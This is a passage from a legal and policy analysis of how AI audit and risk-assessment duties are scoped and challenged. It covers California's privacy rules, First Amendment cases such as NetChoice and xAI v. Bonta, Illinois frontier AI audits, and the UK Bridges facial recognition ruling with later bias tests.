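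Job candidates cannot sue under Local Law 144. They can bring discrimination claims under other laws, and a published audit might help them, but the judge would decide whether the employer discriminated, not whether the audit was broad enough.

The city's Law Department checked each draft before DCWP published it, certifying that the rule would accomplish the purpose of the law and was "narrowly drawn" as far as practicable. The certificate is a standard form that includes no reasons, and city lawyers signed it before they could read any comments on the draft.

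### What California's voters asked for

California's rules come from Proposition 24, a privacy measure that voters approved in 2020. It created the California Privacy Protection Agency and directed it to write rules requiring businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk to carry out yearly cybersecurity audits and regular risk assessments. The measure expressly made the agency responsible for "defining the scope of the audit". It also called for rules on people's right to opt out of automated decisions and to get information about them.

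Only the cybersecurity check is strictly an audit. Its auditor can be an employee, but must be qualified and independent of the work under review. A risk assessment is the company's own analysis of whether the benefits of using personal data outweigh the risks to privacy.

The agency began formal rulemaking in November 2024 with a broad draft, then cut it heavily in May 2025. Its board adopted the final version that July.

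| Subject | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decision technology | Included software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision | Covers only software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making |
| Risk assessments for AI training | Covered training on personal data for uses that included deepfakes and large language models | Covers training for fewer uses, such as major decisions about people and facial recognition |
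| Testing of systems that identify or profile people from physical traits | The business had to check that the system worked and did not discriminate | No separate testing duty |
| Cybersecurity audit | The audit had to explain why any listed safeguard did not apply | The auditor decides which listed safeguards are relevant |
| Reports to the agency | Shortened versions of the risk assessments | Summary information and a signed statement, with full assessments on request |

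Under California's final rules, a company avoids the duties on automated decisions if a person makes the decision and that person understands the software's output, looks at other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A hiring tool can therefore need a bias audit in New York City, because its score carries the most weight, but fall outside California's rules, because a manager reviews the candidates in this way. A tool used for lending or housing can fall under California's rules but not New York City's, which do not cover those decisions.

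Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked for cuts, arguing that the agency was trying to regulate AI when voters had asked it to protect privacy. A group of state legislators made a similar complaint, and in April 2025 Governor Newsom warned the agency about the cost to the technology industry. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, also thought the early draft went too far. Consumer groups and unions opposed the cuts, arguing that companies could escape the rules by putting a person nominally in charge of each decision.

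### The Office of Administrative Law

California has a step that New York City lacks. Before most state regulations can take effect, the Office of Administrative Law (OAL), a separate state office, reviews them along with the agency's record of comments and replies. It has 30 working days and applies six standards. The important ones for the scope of an audit are authority, necessity and clarity:

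- **Authority** means that a statute allows the agency to make the rule. The agency could cite the instruction to define the audit's scope, but it had weaker support for regulating the training of language models.
- **Necessity** means that the record contains substantial evidence that each provision is needed. An agency that wanted auditors to check a particular safeguard would have to explain what problem this solves.
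- **Clarity** means that the people affected can easily understand the rule. A phrase like "generally accepted auditing standards" in the Illinois law might have trouble here, but OAL does not review statutes.

OAL cannot replace the agency's policy choices with its own. If it rejects a rule, it must give written reasons, and the agency can revise the text or appeal to the Governor. An agency can also withdraw provisions because it expects a rejection. In 2020, while OAL was reviewing an earlier set of privacy rules, the state's Attorney General withdrew several sections, including one that required businesses to get explicit consent before using data for a materially different purpose.

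California's Office of Administrative Law approved the audit and risk assessment rules in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest businesses' first cybersecurity audit reports are due in April 2028.

This kind of review catches overly broad rules better than overly narrow ones. OAL examines only the text the agency submits, so it never had to decide whether the provisions on language models were lawful. OAL could reject a rule for covering less than the statute requires, but that is unlikely when the statute lets the agency define the scope. Dropping a disputed provision is also usually the agency's quickest way to get approval.

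### What a California court could review

Any interested person can ask a California court to declare a regulation invalid, which is more generous than the federal rules on standing. The judge may not count OAL's approval in the rule's favour. Under *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), a tax case, when a legislature has given an agency the power to make law, judges ask only whether the rule is within that power and reasonably necessary to its purpose. They defer less to an agency's mere interpretation of a statute. Rules on the scope of the cybersecurity audit get the more deferential review because voters expressly delegated that choice to the agency.

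A business would have a better chance of overturning provisions further from the text of Proposition 24, such as the remaining risk assessments for training facial recognition systems. It could also claim that a compulsory risk assessment violates its constitutional right to free speech, even if the agency has the power to require one under Proposition 24. A consumer group would have standing to argue that the definition of automated decisions is too narrow, but it would have to show that the proposition's text required a broader one. The agency would probably win, because "automated decisionmaking technology" could reasonably mean software that decides without a person.

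Nobody appears to have sued to block the 2025 rules before they took effect. The Chamber of Commerce had sued in 2023 over an earlier batch, which was late and still lacked the sections on audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. It argued that businesses deserved a year to prepare after the agency finished its rules. A trial judge delayed enforcement, but an appeals court reversed the order in February 2024 because Proposition 24 did not guarantee a year's delay. The courts ruled only on timing, not on what the audits should cover.

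## Free-speech challenges to mandated risk assessments and disclosures

A company that cannot persuade an agency to narrow an audit can ask a U.S. court to find that the audit requirement violates the First Amendment's free-speech protections. Companies have used this argument against laws that required them to assess or describe risks, and have won several times in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Most of these cases did not involve AI, and none concerned an audit of a frontier developer.

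### Three levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering up the state motto on his licence plate. Companies can rely on the same principle. If a law orders a company to publish information or write a report, judges treat this as compelled speech and ask how strong the government's justification is. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

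| Test | When judges use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates what somebody says, and the speech is not commercial | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny (the *Central Hudson* test) | The speech is commercial | A substantial interest, and a law that directly advances it and is no more extensive than necessary |
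| The *Zauderer* test | The law requires a commercial disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*, so the choice of test often settles the case.

The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Judges disagree about how far the test extends beyond misleading advertisements. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial subject.

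Courts have since treated scientific disputes as controversies too. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that judges struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a state would struggle to persuade a court to apply the *Zauderer* test to a disclosure about catastrophic risk.

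A requirement to publish AI risk reports might not get intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech. In its narrowest sense, commercial speech only proposes a sale. To decide whether other speech is commercial, judges consider whether it is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A mandated risk report is not an advertisement, and a company seldom gains financially by publishing one.

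### Assessing harm to children

The leading ruling on mandated risk assessments is the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. The Act required a company to write an assessment before offering an online product that children were likely to use. The assessment covered up to eight questions, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", whether the algorithms could harm them, and whether the product had features to keep people using it for longer. The company then had to make a timed plan to reduce any risk it found. Penalties were up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

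NetChoice, the trade association that later opposed the Illinois audit bill, sued in December 2022, and a trial judge blocked the whole Act. In August 2024 the appeals court upheld the block on the assessments and sent most of the other provisions back to the trial court to reconsider.

California argued that the assessments were incidental to its rules on children's data and that they stayed confidential even after the state received them. The judges rejected both arguments. They reasoned that the provision mainly made companies give an opinion on potential harm to children, which is speech. The Supreme Court had also applied the First Amendment to information that only officials would see, in a 2021 case about charities that had to give California the names of their major donors.

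The judges also objected that the law turned companies into "censors for the State". At the hearing, California suggested that a company could estimate the risk of exposure without deciding what was harmful. The judges answered with the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more material on the subject. The company cannot tell whether this is a risk until it decides whether the extra material is harmful.

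The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail, according to Tech Policy Press' *Federal Appeals Court Narrows Injunction of California Age-Appropriate Design Code*. The judges wrote, in a passage quoted by the think tank AEI, that California was trying to "indirectly censor the material available to children online" by leaving companies to decide what was harmful. They thought the state could have encouraged voluntary content filters or educated parents instead.

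The court added a qualification that could help states defend AI audits. It said a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable, because the problem in this case was that the risk to be reported was children seeing disfavoured speech.

The ruling could still affect many laws. The National Law Review counted 18 state consumer privacy laws that required similar assessments for high-risk uses of data. In the California dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later granted NetChoice a second injunction in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). The Ninth Circuit upheld part of that injunction and set aside part in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

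In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed a bill that repeals the Act and replaces it with a similar but stricter law, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). He also signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots. South Carolina's design code for children's online services also requires third-party audits. If these auditors have to judge whether a conversation could harm a child, companies can rely directly on the 2024 ruling. The ruling would be harder to use against an audit of security or data handling.

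### Reporting on hate speech and misinformation

The same three Ninth Circuit judges decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) less than three weeks after the *NetChoice* ruling. The case concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year. Companies had to state whether their terms of service defined six categories of content, including hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and provide any definitions. They also had to describe their policies on each category and report how many posts they had acted on. A company that left out required information could face a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

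California called this a transparency measure because a company without a policy could report that it had none. The trial judge agreed and applied the *Zauderer* test. The appeals court reversed. It accepted that a company's existing terms and moderation policies may be commercial speech but held that the company's opinions about those policies are not. Deciding whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation means taking a position on a political dispute.

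The judges also rejected the idea that speech becomes commercial whenever customers might find it useful. They wrote that some customers might want to know the political affiliations of a company's managers, but a law forcing the company to disclose those affiliations would not regulate commercial speech.

California did not defend the provisions under strict scrutiny. The judges suggested narrower alternatives, such as having companies disclose a sample of the posts they removed, but did not say these would be constitutional. They left open whether the state could require companies to publish their terms of service and describe how they enforce those terms.

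The part they left open resembles the frontier AI framework duty in some ways, because a developer also has to describe its own rules and how it follows them. But California's social media law required companies to report only on policies they already had, and its requirements on the six categories still failed. A frontier developer has to write a framework even if it doesn't want one.

### xAI and the training-data summaries

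The first major free-speech case about an AI disclosure law concerns AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI available in California must publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law also covers models released since 2022. It has no enforcement provision, so the Attorney General would probably have to enforce it through California's unfair competition law.

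xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his order.

xAI argued that the state wanted to influence what its chatbot says by exposing allegedly biased training data. Bernal found nothing in the law to support this. The remark about bias that xAI relied on came from a labour federation that supported the bill. He held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. For example, somebody with medical questions might want to know whether a developer used medical data.

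In his order, Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is stricter than the *Zauderer* framework that Mondaq reports he used. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson* but had not shown that it was likely to win. Evidence might later show that the summaries were of little use to consumers, or that the state had asked for more than it needed.

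Bernal also rejected xAI's argument that the law was too vague. Although "high-level summary" is imprecise, a list of required information follows it. He did not consider the list's incompleteness a problem, since courts have upheld laws with no list at all. Illinois could use this reasoning to defend its requirements for audit reports, because the legislature listed what the reports must contain. The reasoning would help less in defending the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards", which no list explains.

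On appeal, xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California and its supporters want the most lenient test, according to Transformer. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed standard whenever a law gives the public accurate information about commercial products. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) says xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business and has not identified any concrete burden.

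Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position when they heard the case on 18 November 2026. They cited recent Ninth Circuit rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

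### A climate ruling that divides facts from forecasts

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *U.S. Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, on two California laws about companies' climate disclosures, may matter more for AI audits than the training-data case. The court ruled nine days before the xAI hearing. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026) summarises the ruling.

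The court let California require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. It treated these figures as commercial speech because they concern a company's operations and matter to investors, and it found the requirement likely to survive intermediate scrutiny.

The court blocked the requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers. Companies may have to estimate these figures, which describe what independent businesses do. The court also blocked all of the second law, which required companies to report their climate-related financial risks and the measures they had taken in response. The judges found that this law required predictions and value judgements about climate change and future business conditions. They applied strict scrutiny and suggested that the state could encourage voluntary reports instead.

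A summary of training data is much closer to an emissions figure than to a climate-risk report, because a developer knows, or can find out, what it collected and when. A frontier developer's assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like a climate-risk report, since it predicts rare future events and describes the company's response.

### Trade secrets as property

Developers can also object that a required disclosure takes their property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. A pesticide company that had given research data to federal regulators had a claim if the law guaranteed confidentiality when it submitted the data, but not if the law at that time allowed regulators to disclose them.

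Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the law's reach back to older models helps xAI, because developers who built those models could not have known that they would have to describe their training data. But xAI first has to show that a general summary would reveal a trade secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, and OpenAI's was especially general. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

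A takings claim against the Illinois audit would be weaker, because developers know about the duty long in advance and the Act lets them protect their trade secrets. A developer might have a claim if the state rejected its redactions and published the information anyway. The redactions that protect the state from a takings claim also make the report less useful to readers, so the duty could be harder to defend as a way of informing them.

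### Colorado's impact assessments and the federal task force

The Colorado law that xAI challenged in April 2026 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to complete impact assessments. According to Baker Botts, xAI claimed that the law would force it to change its chatbot's training and answers to match Colorado's views on contested subjects, and to publish statements about how it reduces bias. HR Dive quotes xAI's claim that Colorado was trying to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems.

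The law's definition of discrimination strengthened this argument. It exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, and xAI argued that this exemption treated people unequally by race. A company assessing its system would have to use the state's definition to decide which differences between groups counted. The judges in *X Corp.* had objected to a similar requirement that companies describe their practices in the state's terms. Colorado could have replied that its assessments concerned decisions about loans and jobs, not the spread of ideas, and that discrimination laws already require employers to examine such differences.

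The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A month earlier, Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) had reported that the White House had put a draft of the order on hold. In the final order, Trump also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment by making AI companies disclose information. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois could fit that description.

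The task force would probably need a company's help to make a free-speech claim, since the federal government has no free-speech rights of its own to assert against a state. The task force could sue alone on other grounds, for example that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with federal law.

Colorado later replaced its law with a narrower one on automated decisions with serious consequences, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). xAI therefore got much of what it wanted without a ruling on whether the state could require the original impact assessments.

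### What makes an assessment vulnerable

The California rulings show which kinds of duty are most at risk:

| What the company must report | Level of scrutiny | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its product could expose children to harmful content, and how it will reduce the risk | Strict | Blocked |
| Whether and how it defines hate speech, misinformation and similar categories | Strict | Blocked |
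| Its climate-related financial risks and its response | Strict | Blocked |
| Emissions by its suppliers and customers | Strict | Blocked |
| Its own emissions, including those from purchased energy | Intermediate | In force |
| A summary of its training data | Intermediate | In force, with an appeal pending |

All the rulings in the table came at the preliminary stage, so later evidence could change the results.

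The clearest division is between reporting facts and giving opinions. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts connected to a product and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. The advice is sound but hard to follow in a safety law, because a factual disclosure, such as a list of the tests a developer ran, may be useless to a reader who doesn't know what the results mean.

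Judges are most suspicious of mandated assessments when a company has to evaluate lawful speech. Assessing whether a model helps people make nerve gas also involves the model's words, but it concerns a physical danger rather than the merit of an idea. Still, the court blocked the climate-risk law even though it had nothing to do with harmful content, so avoiding speech-related harms does not guarantee that a mandate will survive.

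Keeping an assessment confidential does not exempt it from the First Amendment, as the *NetChoice* case against California showed. Confidentiality can reduce the burden on the company and protect its trade secrets. But the state's best argument for treating the report as commercial speech is that it helps customers or investors, and that argument is hard to make if only officials read the report.

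### Would an audit of catastrophic-risk controls survive?

A developer challenging the Illinois audit would probably start with the framework, especially the thresholds for treating a model as dangerous. The developer would argue that setting a threshold, like preparing the climate-risk reports, combines a prediction with a value judgement, and that it must do this using the state's definition of catastrophic risk.

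The lawyers would also object that the developer has to pay for criticism of its own controls and then publish it. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make a mushroom grower pay for generic advertising it disagreed with. They could add that Illinois had a less restrictive option, since California is setting up a voluntary scheme and six large AI companies have promised the White House to hire external auditors.

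Illinois would reply that most of the audit regulates conduct. Hiring an auditor and giving it access to files are not speech, even though they lead to a report. The state would compare the report to the audited accounts that listed companies have published for decades, and would describe the central finding, whether the developer did what it promised, as a fact about the developer's own operations, like its emissions. Because the aim is to prevent mass deaths, not to discourage ideas, the qualification in the *NetChoice* ruling would help the state. Voluntary promises are a poor substitute for an audit because companies can drop them at any time.

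The state's argument is stronger for the audit than for the framework. Checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised doesn't require anyone to give an opinion on how dangerous AI is. The required assessment of internal controls involves more judgement, but it still concerns the developer's own conduct. A court that treated the audit report as commercial speech would probably uphold the requirement. The state might have trouble showing that the report is commercial speech, because the audit covers risks from models that staff use internally and customers may never buy. It could argue that investors need the information, as the court accepted for emissions disclosures.

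Under strict scrutiny, few judges would deny that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, but they would ask for evidence that the Illinois audit helps prevent one. The audit's limited scope could then count against the state, because auditors who cannot question a weak framework might do little to reduce the danger.

Widening the audit could make it more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. If auditors had to judge whether the framework was adequate, as the draft Great American AI Act proposes, their reports would contain more opinions on contested science. A federal law would face the same objection, because the First Amendment also applies to Congress. Adding the risk of harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice covers, would make the audit more like the children's design code, because somebody would have to decide which kinds of persuasion are harmful.

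A state could avoid some of these objections by regulating conduct directly. It could order developers to run particular tests and keep particular safeguards, and send inspectors to check. Such a law would interfere more with a developer's business but require less speech than Illinois's approach, which lets developers write their own rules.

A developer might end the audit without challenging it directly, by persuading a court to block the framework duty. The auditor would then lose the main document to check against, and the court would have to decide whether the legislature would have wanted the rest of the law without that duty. The Act in the *NetChoice* case gave companies that substantially complied with its assessment duty 90 days to fix other violations. The trial judge thought the whole Act had to be blocked along with the assessments, but the appeals court found that conclusion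 premature.

The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial judges in California, so they would directly affect a challenge to SB 53. Judges hearing cases about the Illinois law or New York's RAISE Act are in other circuits and could rule differently.

xAI seems the likeliest challenger, since it sued over state AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota within seven months. The Minnesota case is a warning about timing. xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, but asked for an injunction only three days before the ban took effect. The judge refused, mainly because of the delay, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). A developer that wants to stop the Illinois audit before January 2028 should therefore sue well before the deadline.

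## The UK ruling on untested police facial recognition

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a campaigner persuaded the Court of Appeal that a police force had checked its AI software too little, whereas the companies that went to court in the United States mostly wanted to assess or disclose less. The judges applied general laws on privacy, data protection and equality to live facial recognition, rather than an audit law, and interpreted the equality law as imposing something close to a duty to test.

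### How the system worked

South Wales Police used a facial recognition system called AFR Locate about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events. Officers mounted cameras on vans or poles. NEC's NeoFace Watch software picked out each face, expressed its features as numbers, and compared them with photographs on a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If the similarity score for a comparison passed a threshold, an officer looked at the two pictures and decided whether colleagues should approach the person. The software immediately deleted the facial data of everyone who did not match.

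The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but the police can change it. Lowering it makes the software flag more innocent people, and raising it makes the software miss more people on the list. The cameras may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, nearly all belonging to people the police had no interest in.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued with the support of the human rights group Liberty. He said the cameras had filmed him in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The police could not check this, but they accepted his account and did not dispute his right to sue. Bridges did not claim that the software had mistaken him for someone else.

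Bridges brought a judicial review, a case in which judges decide whether a public body has acted lawfully. Two High Court judges dismissed his claim in September 2019. They accepted that scanning faces interferes with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but thought existing laws and police policies regulated the scanning well enough. They said his complaint about bias had "an air of unreality" because he had no firm evidence that the software was biased and an officer checked every match. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three of his five grounds.

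### The data protection assessment

The appeal judges held that the police policies gave individual officers too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. One watchlist category, people "where intelligence is required", could include anyone who interested the police. The interference with private life therefore did not meet Article 8's requirement that it be "in accordance with the law".

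The breach of Article 8 also made the force's data protection impact assessment unlawful. Before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk, police must write an assessment that describes the risks and how they will deal with them. The force had discussed Article 8 and concluded that its system would comply. Because that conclusion was wrong, the judges held that the force had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights.

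This finding gives limited guidance on scope because the judges treated it as an "inevitable consequence" of their ruling on Article 8. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, had also complained that the assessment ignored possible racial and gender bias, but the judges did not rule on this because it fell outside the ground of appeal. They also left in place the lower court's lenient test, under which an assessment fails if its approach is "demonstrably false" or "clearly lacking". A police force that gets the law right and makes a conscientious effort would probably pass this test.

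### The equality duty as a duty to test

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges argued that the force had never found out whether NeoFace Watch discriminated, though he did not allege that it did. The force had written only one equality assessment, in April 2017.

The Court of Appeal relied on principles from earlier equality cases. A public body must consider the effects of a policy before adopting it and keep considering them afterwards, and it cannot delegate this duty. If it lacks relevant information, it must take reasonable steps to get it, though the law "does not require the impossible". The lower court had asked whether anyone had evidence of bias. The appeal judges thought this was backwards, since the duty is meant to stop public bodies from overlooking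 such evidence.

The judges also rejected the argument that an officer's check of each match was enough, because people make mistakes when they identify strangers and the check could not show whether the software was biased. The fact that the force was only running a trial did not excuse it, because a trial is a good time to gather that information.

The force's own evidence on bias came from a police constable, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts. Of these, 208 were false, and 98.5 per cent of the false alerts concerned people he classed as "white north European". He said he had seen no bias. The judges pointed out that he did not know how many people of each group had walked past the cameras.

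The missing number, the share of the crowd from other groups, could reverse his conclusion. On his figures, about three of the false alerts concerned people from those groups. If they made up 1 per cent of the crowd, the software wrongly flagged them nearly one and a half times as often as white people. If they made up 10 per cent, it flagged them about an eighth as often. The software deleted the data of people who did not match, so the force could not get the number from ordinary deployments and needed a separate test on people whose identities it already knew.

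### The vendor's secrets and the experts

Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave evidence for Bridges. He explained that facial recognition software can make more mistakes with groups poorly represented in its training photographs, and that the police did not seem to know what was in NEC's training data. Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, replied that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its precise make-up was commercially sensitive. Jain answered that neither he nor the police could assess the software without that information.

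The judges refused to choose between the two experts, since that is not their role in a judicial review. It was enough that the evidence showed a real question that the force had never tried to answer, "either directly or by way of independent verification". They wrote that NEC's secrecy might be understandable but did not relieve the force of its own duty. They also noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement to answer the lawsuit, not to check its software.

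The ruling therefore makes the public body that buys the software responsible for dealing with a vendor's secrecy. The body can negotiate for access, have somebody test the product, or choose another vendor. Testing is probably the easiest, since it does not require the training data. Goyal and colleagues found in their fairness experiment that an auditor can measure a gap between groups fairly well from a system's outputs.

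### What the judges left open

The Court of Appeal did not find that the software was biased. It did not decide who should test it, how many people the test should include or what error rate would be acceptable. It said it hoped police forces would do "everything reasonable" to make sure their software had no racial or gender bias.

The equality duty also concerns how a body makes a decision, not what it decides. A force that tested its software, found a gap between groups and seriously considered it could keep using the software without breaching section 149. People disadvantaged by the software could still bring an ordinary discrimination claim.

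The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully, a remedy both sides agreed was enough. It did not order the force to stop using the system or to test it by a certain date.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

In 2021 London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) obtained government funding for tests. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, won the contract to evaluate the software that the Met and South Wales Police used. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the method. In July and August 2022, test subjects of known age, sex and ethnicity walked through the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The testers saved the video and later ran it against the subjects' own photographs and 178,000 other faces, with equal numbers from each demographic group. Because they knew who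 each subject was, they could count both missed and false matches.

At the default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89 per cent of people on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, it wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 people not on it. With a watchlist of 1,000, the figure was 1 in 60,000, because a shorter list offers fewer chances of a false match. Earlier versions had recognised about 72 per cent and wrongly flagged about 1 in 1,000.

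The software recognised Asian women most often and Black women least often, but the differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant. The difference by age was. The software recognised 83 per cent of subjects under 20 and 90 per cent of older ones, partly because taller people hid the younger subjects from the camera. False matches depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Test subjects whom the software falsely matched | Difference between groups |
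|---|---|---|
| 0.64 or higher | None | None |
| 0.62 | One | Not statistically significant |
| 0.60 | Seven | Not statistically significant |
| 0.58 and 0.56 | More | Significant, with more Black subjects than Asian or White ones |

Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.6 where possible. He later told a parliamentary committee that he did not believe the police used the low thresholds at which the bias appeared (Biometric Update, *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*). The police emphasised that some settings produced no significant differences (Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*), while the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) emphasised that the software had significant race and sex biases, which the police could mitigate by choosing the right settings. Both descriptions are defensible because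 the police choose the threshold and no law sets one.

The study greatly improved on Edgell's figures, but it had limits. With only seven people falsely matched at 0.6, it could have detected only a large difference between groups. It included only Asian, Black and White people, leaving out those of mixed or other ethnicity. It also did not test the officers who review matches, so it could not show whether they correct the software's mistakes or add their own.

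### Other software, tested later

A good test result for one facial recognition product does not carry over to another. When the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested NEC's software on searches of still photographs after an event, the software ranked the correct person first every time, for every group. But all UK police forces search the Police National Database with software from another company, Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the government commissioned a test of that software in winter 2023. NPL's report (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) is dated October 2025, and the government published it that December.

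The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee police forces, said the report revealed a "concerning in-built bias" (DIGIT). The commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". More than five years after *Bridges*, the Information Commissioner's Office complained that it had not already heard about the bias, which was in software that every force used.

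NPL has also tested software from Idemia for a new national matching service. According to the Home Office, the results will inform the settings, staff training and the rollout. Testing before the launch is closer to what the Court of Appeal wanted. In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reported on live facial recognition software from Corsight, which Essex Police planned to use. All three tests reused the images NPL had collected in 2022. Reusing them makes the products easier to compare, but any gap in that collection, such as the missing ethnic groups, also affects the later tests.

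### The 2026 challenge in London

In February 2024 police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after the Met's facial recognition software matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a judicial review. The Met rewrote its policy that September and later paid Thompson a settlement. He and Carlo then challenged the new policy.

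Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey, dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* on 21 April 2026. The claimants had argued only that the facial recognition policy gave officers too much discretion, especially over where to put the cameras. The judges found that, unlike the policy in *Bridges*, this one set clear limits on why and where the police could use facial recognition and whom they could look for.

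The claimants did not rely on the equality duty, so the judges did not have to decide whether the NPL study was enough to fulfil it. The judges were not shown the text of the study and took its findings on race and sex from a Met witness, whom the claimants did not contradict. They described the argument about racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted". The Met had meanwhile raised its threshold to 0.64 and recorded 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025. These figures are encouraging, but it remains open whether a test from 2022 still satisfies a continuing duty.

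The judges also refused to admit expert evidence, which Bridges's success might have encouraged the claimants to submit. Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, had calculated that the policy would let the police put cameras in 85 per cent of London, a figure he later reduced to 62 per cent. The judges held that his calculation did not help them decide whether the policy was lawful. Jain's evidence in *Bridges* had been useful because it showed that the police had failed to look into a known risk. Utley's evidence was closer to an argument about how widely the police should use the technology.

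Thompson said he would appeal. Big Brother Watch welcomed a government promise to put a legal framework before Parliament in *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*. Ball (2026) reported in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* that there was still no specific legislation in May 2026. A month later, the Met announced plans for cameras in the West End by the end of the year, while campaigners urged it to wait for Parliament (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026).

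### Which grounds reach a narrow test

A public body acts illegally if it misunderstands or breaks the law that governs its decision. Bridges won on this ground, and the judges decided for themselves what each statute required. This ground works best when a statute specifies what to assess, as environmental law did in the UK Supreme Court's *Finch* ruling. The equality duty covers characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, so it would not require a body to check whether hackers could break into its software.

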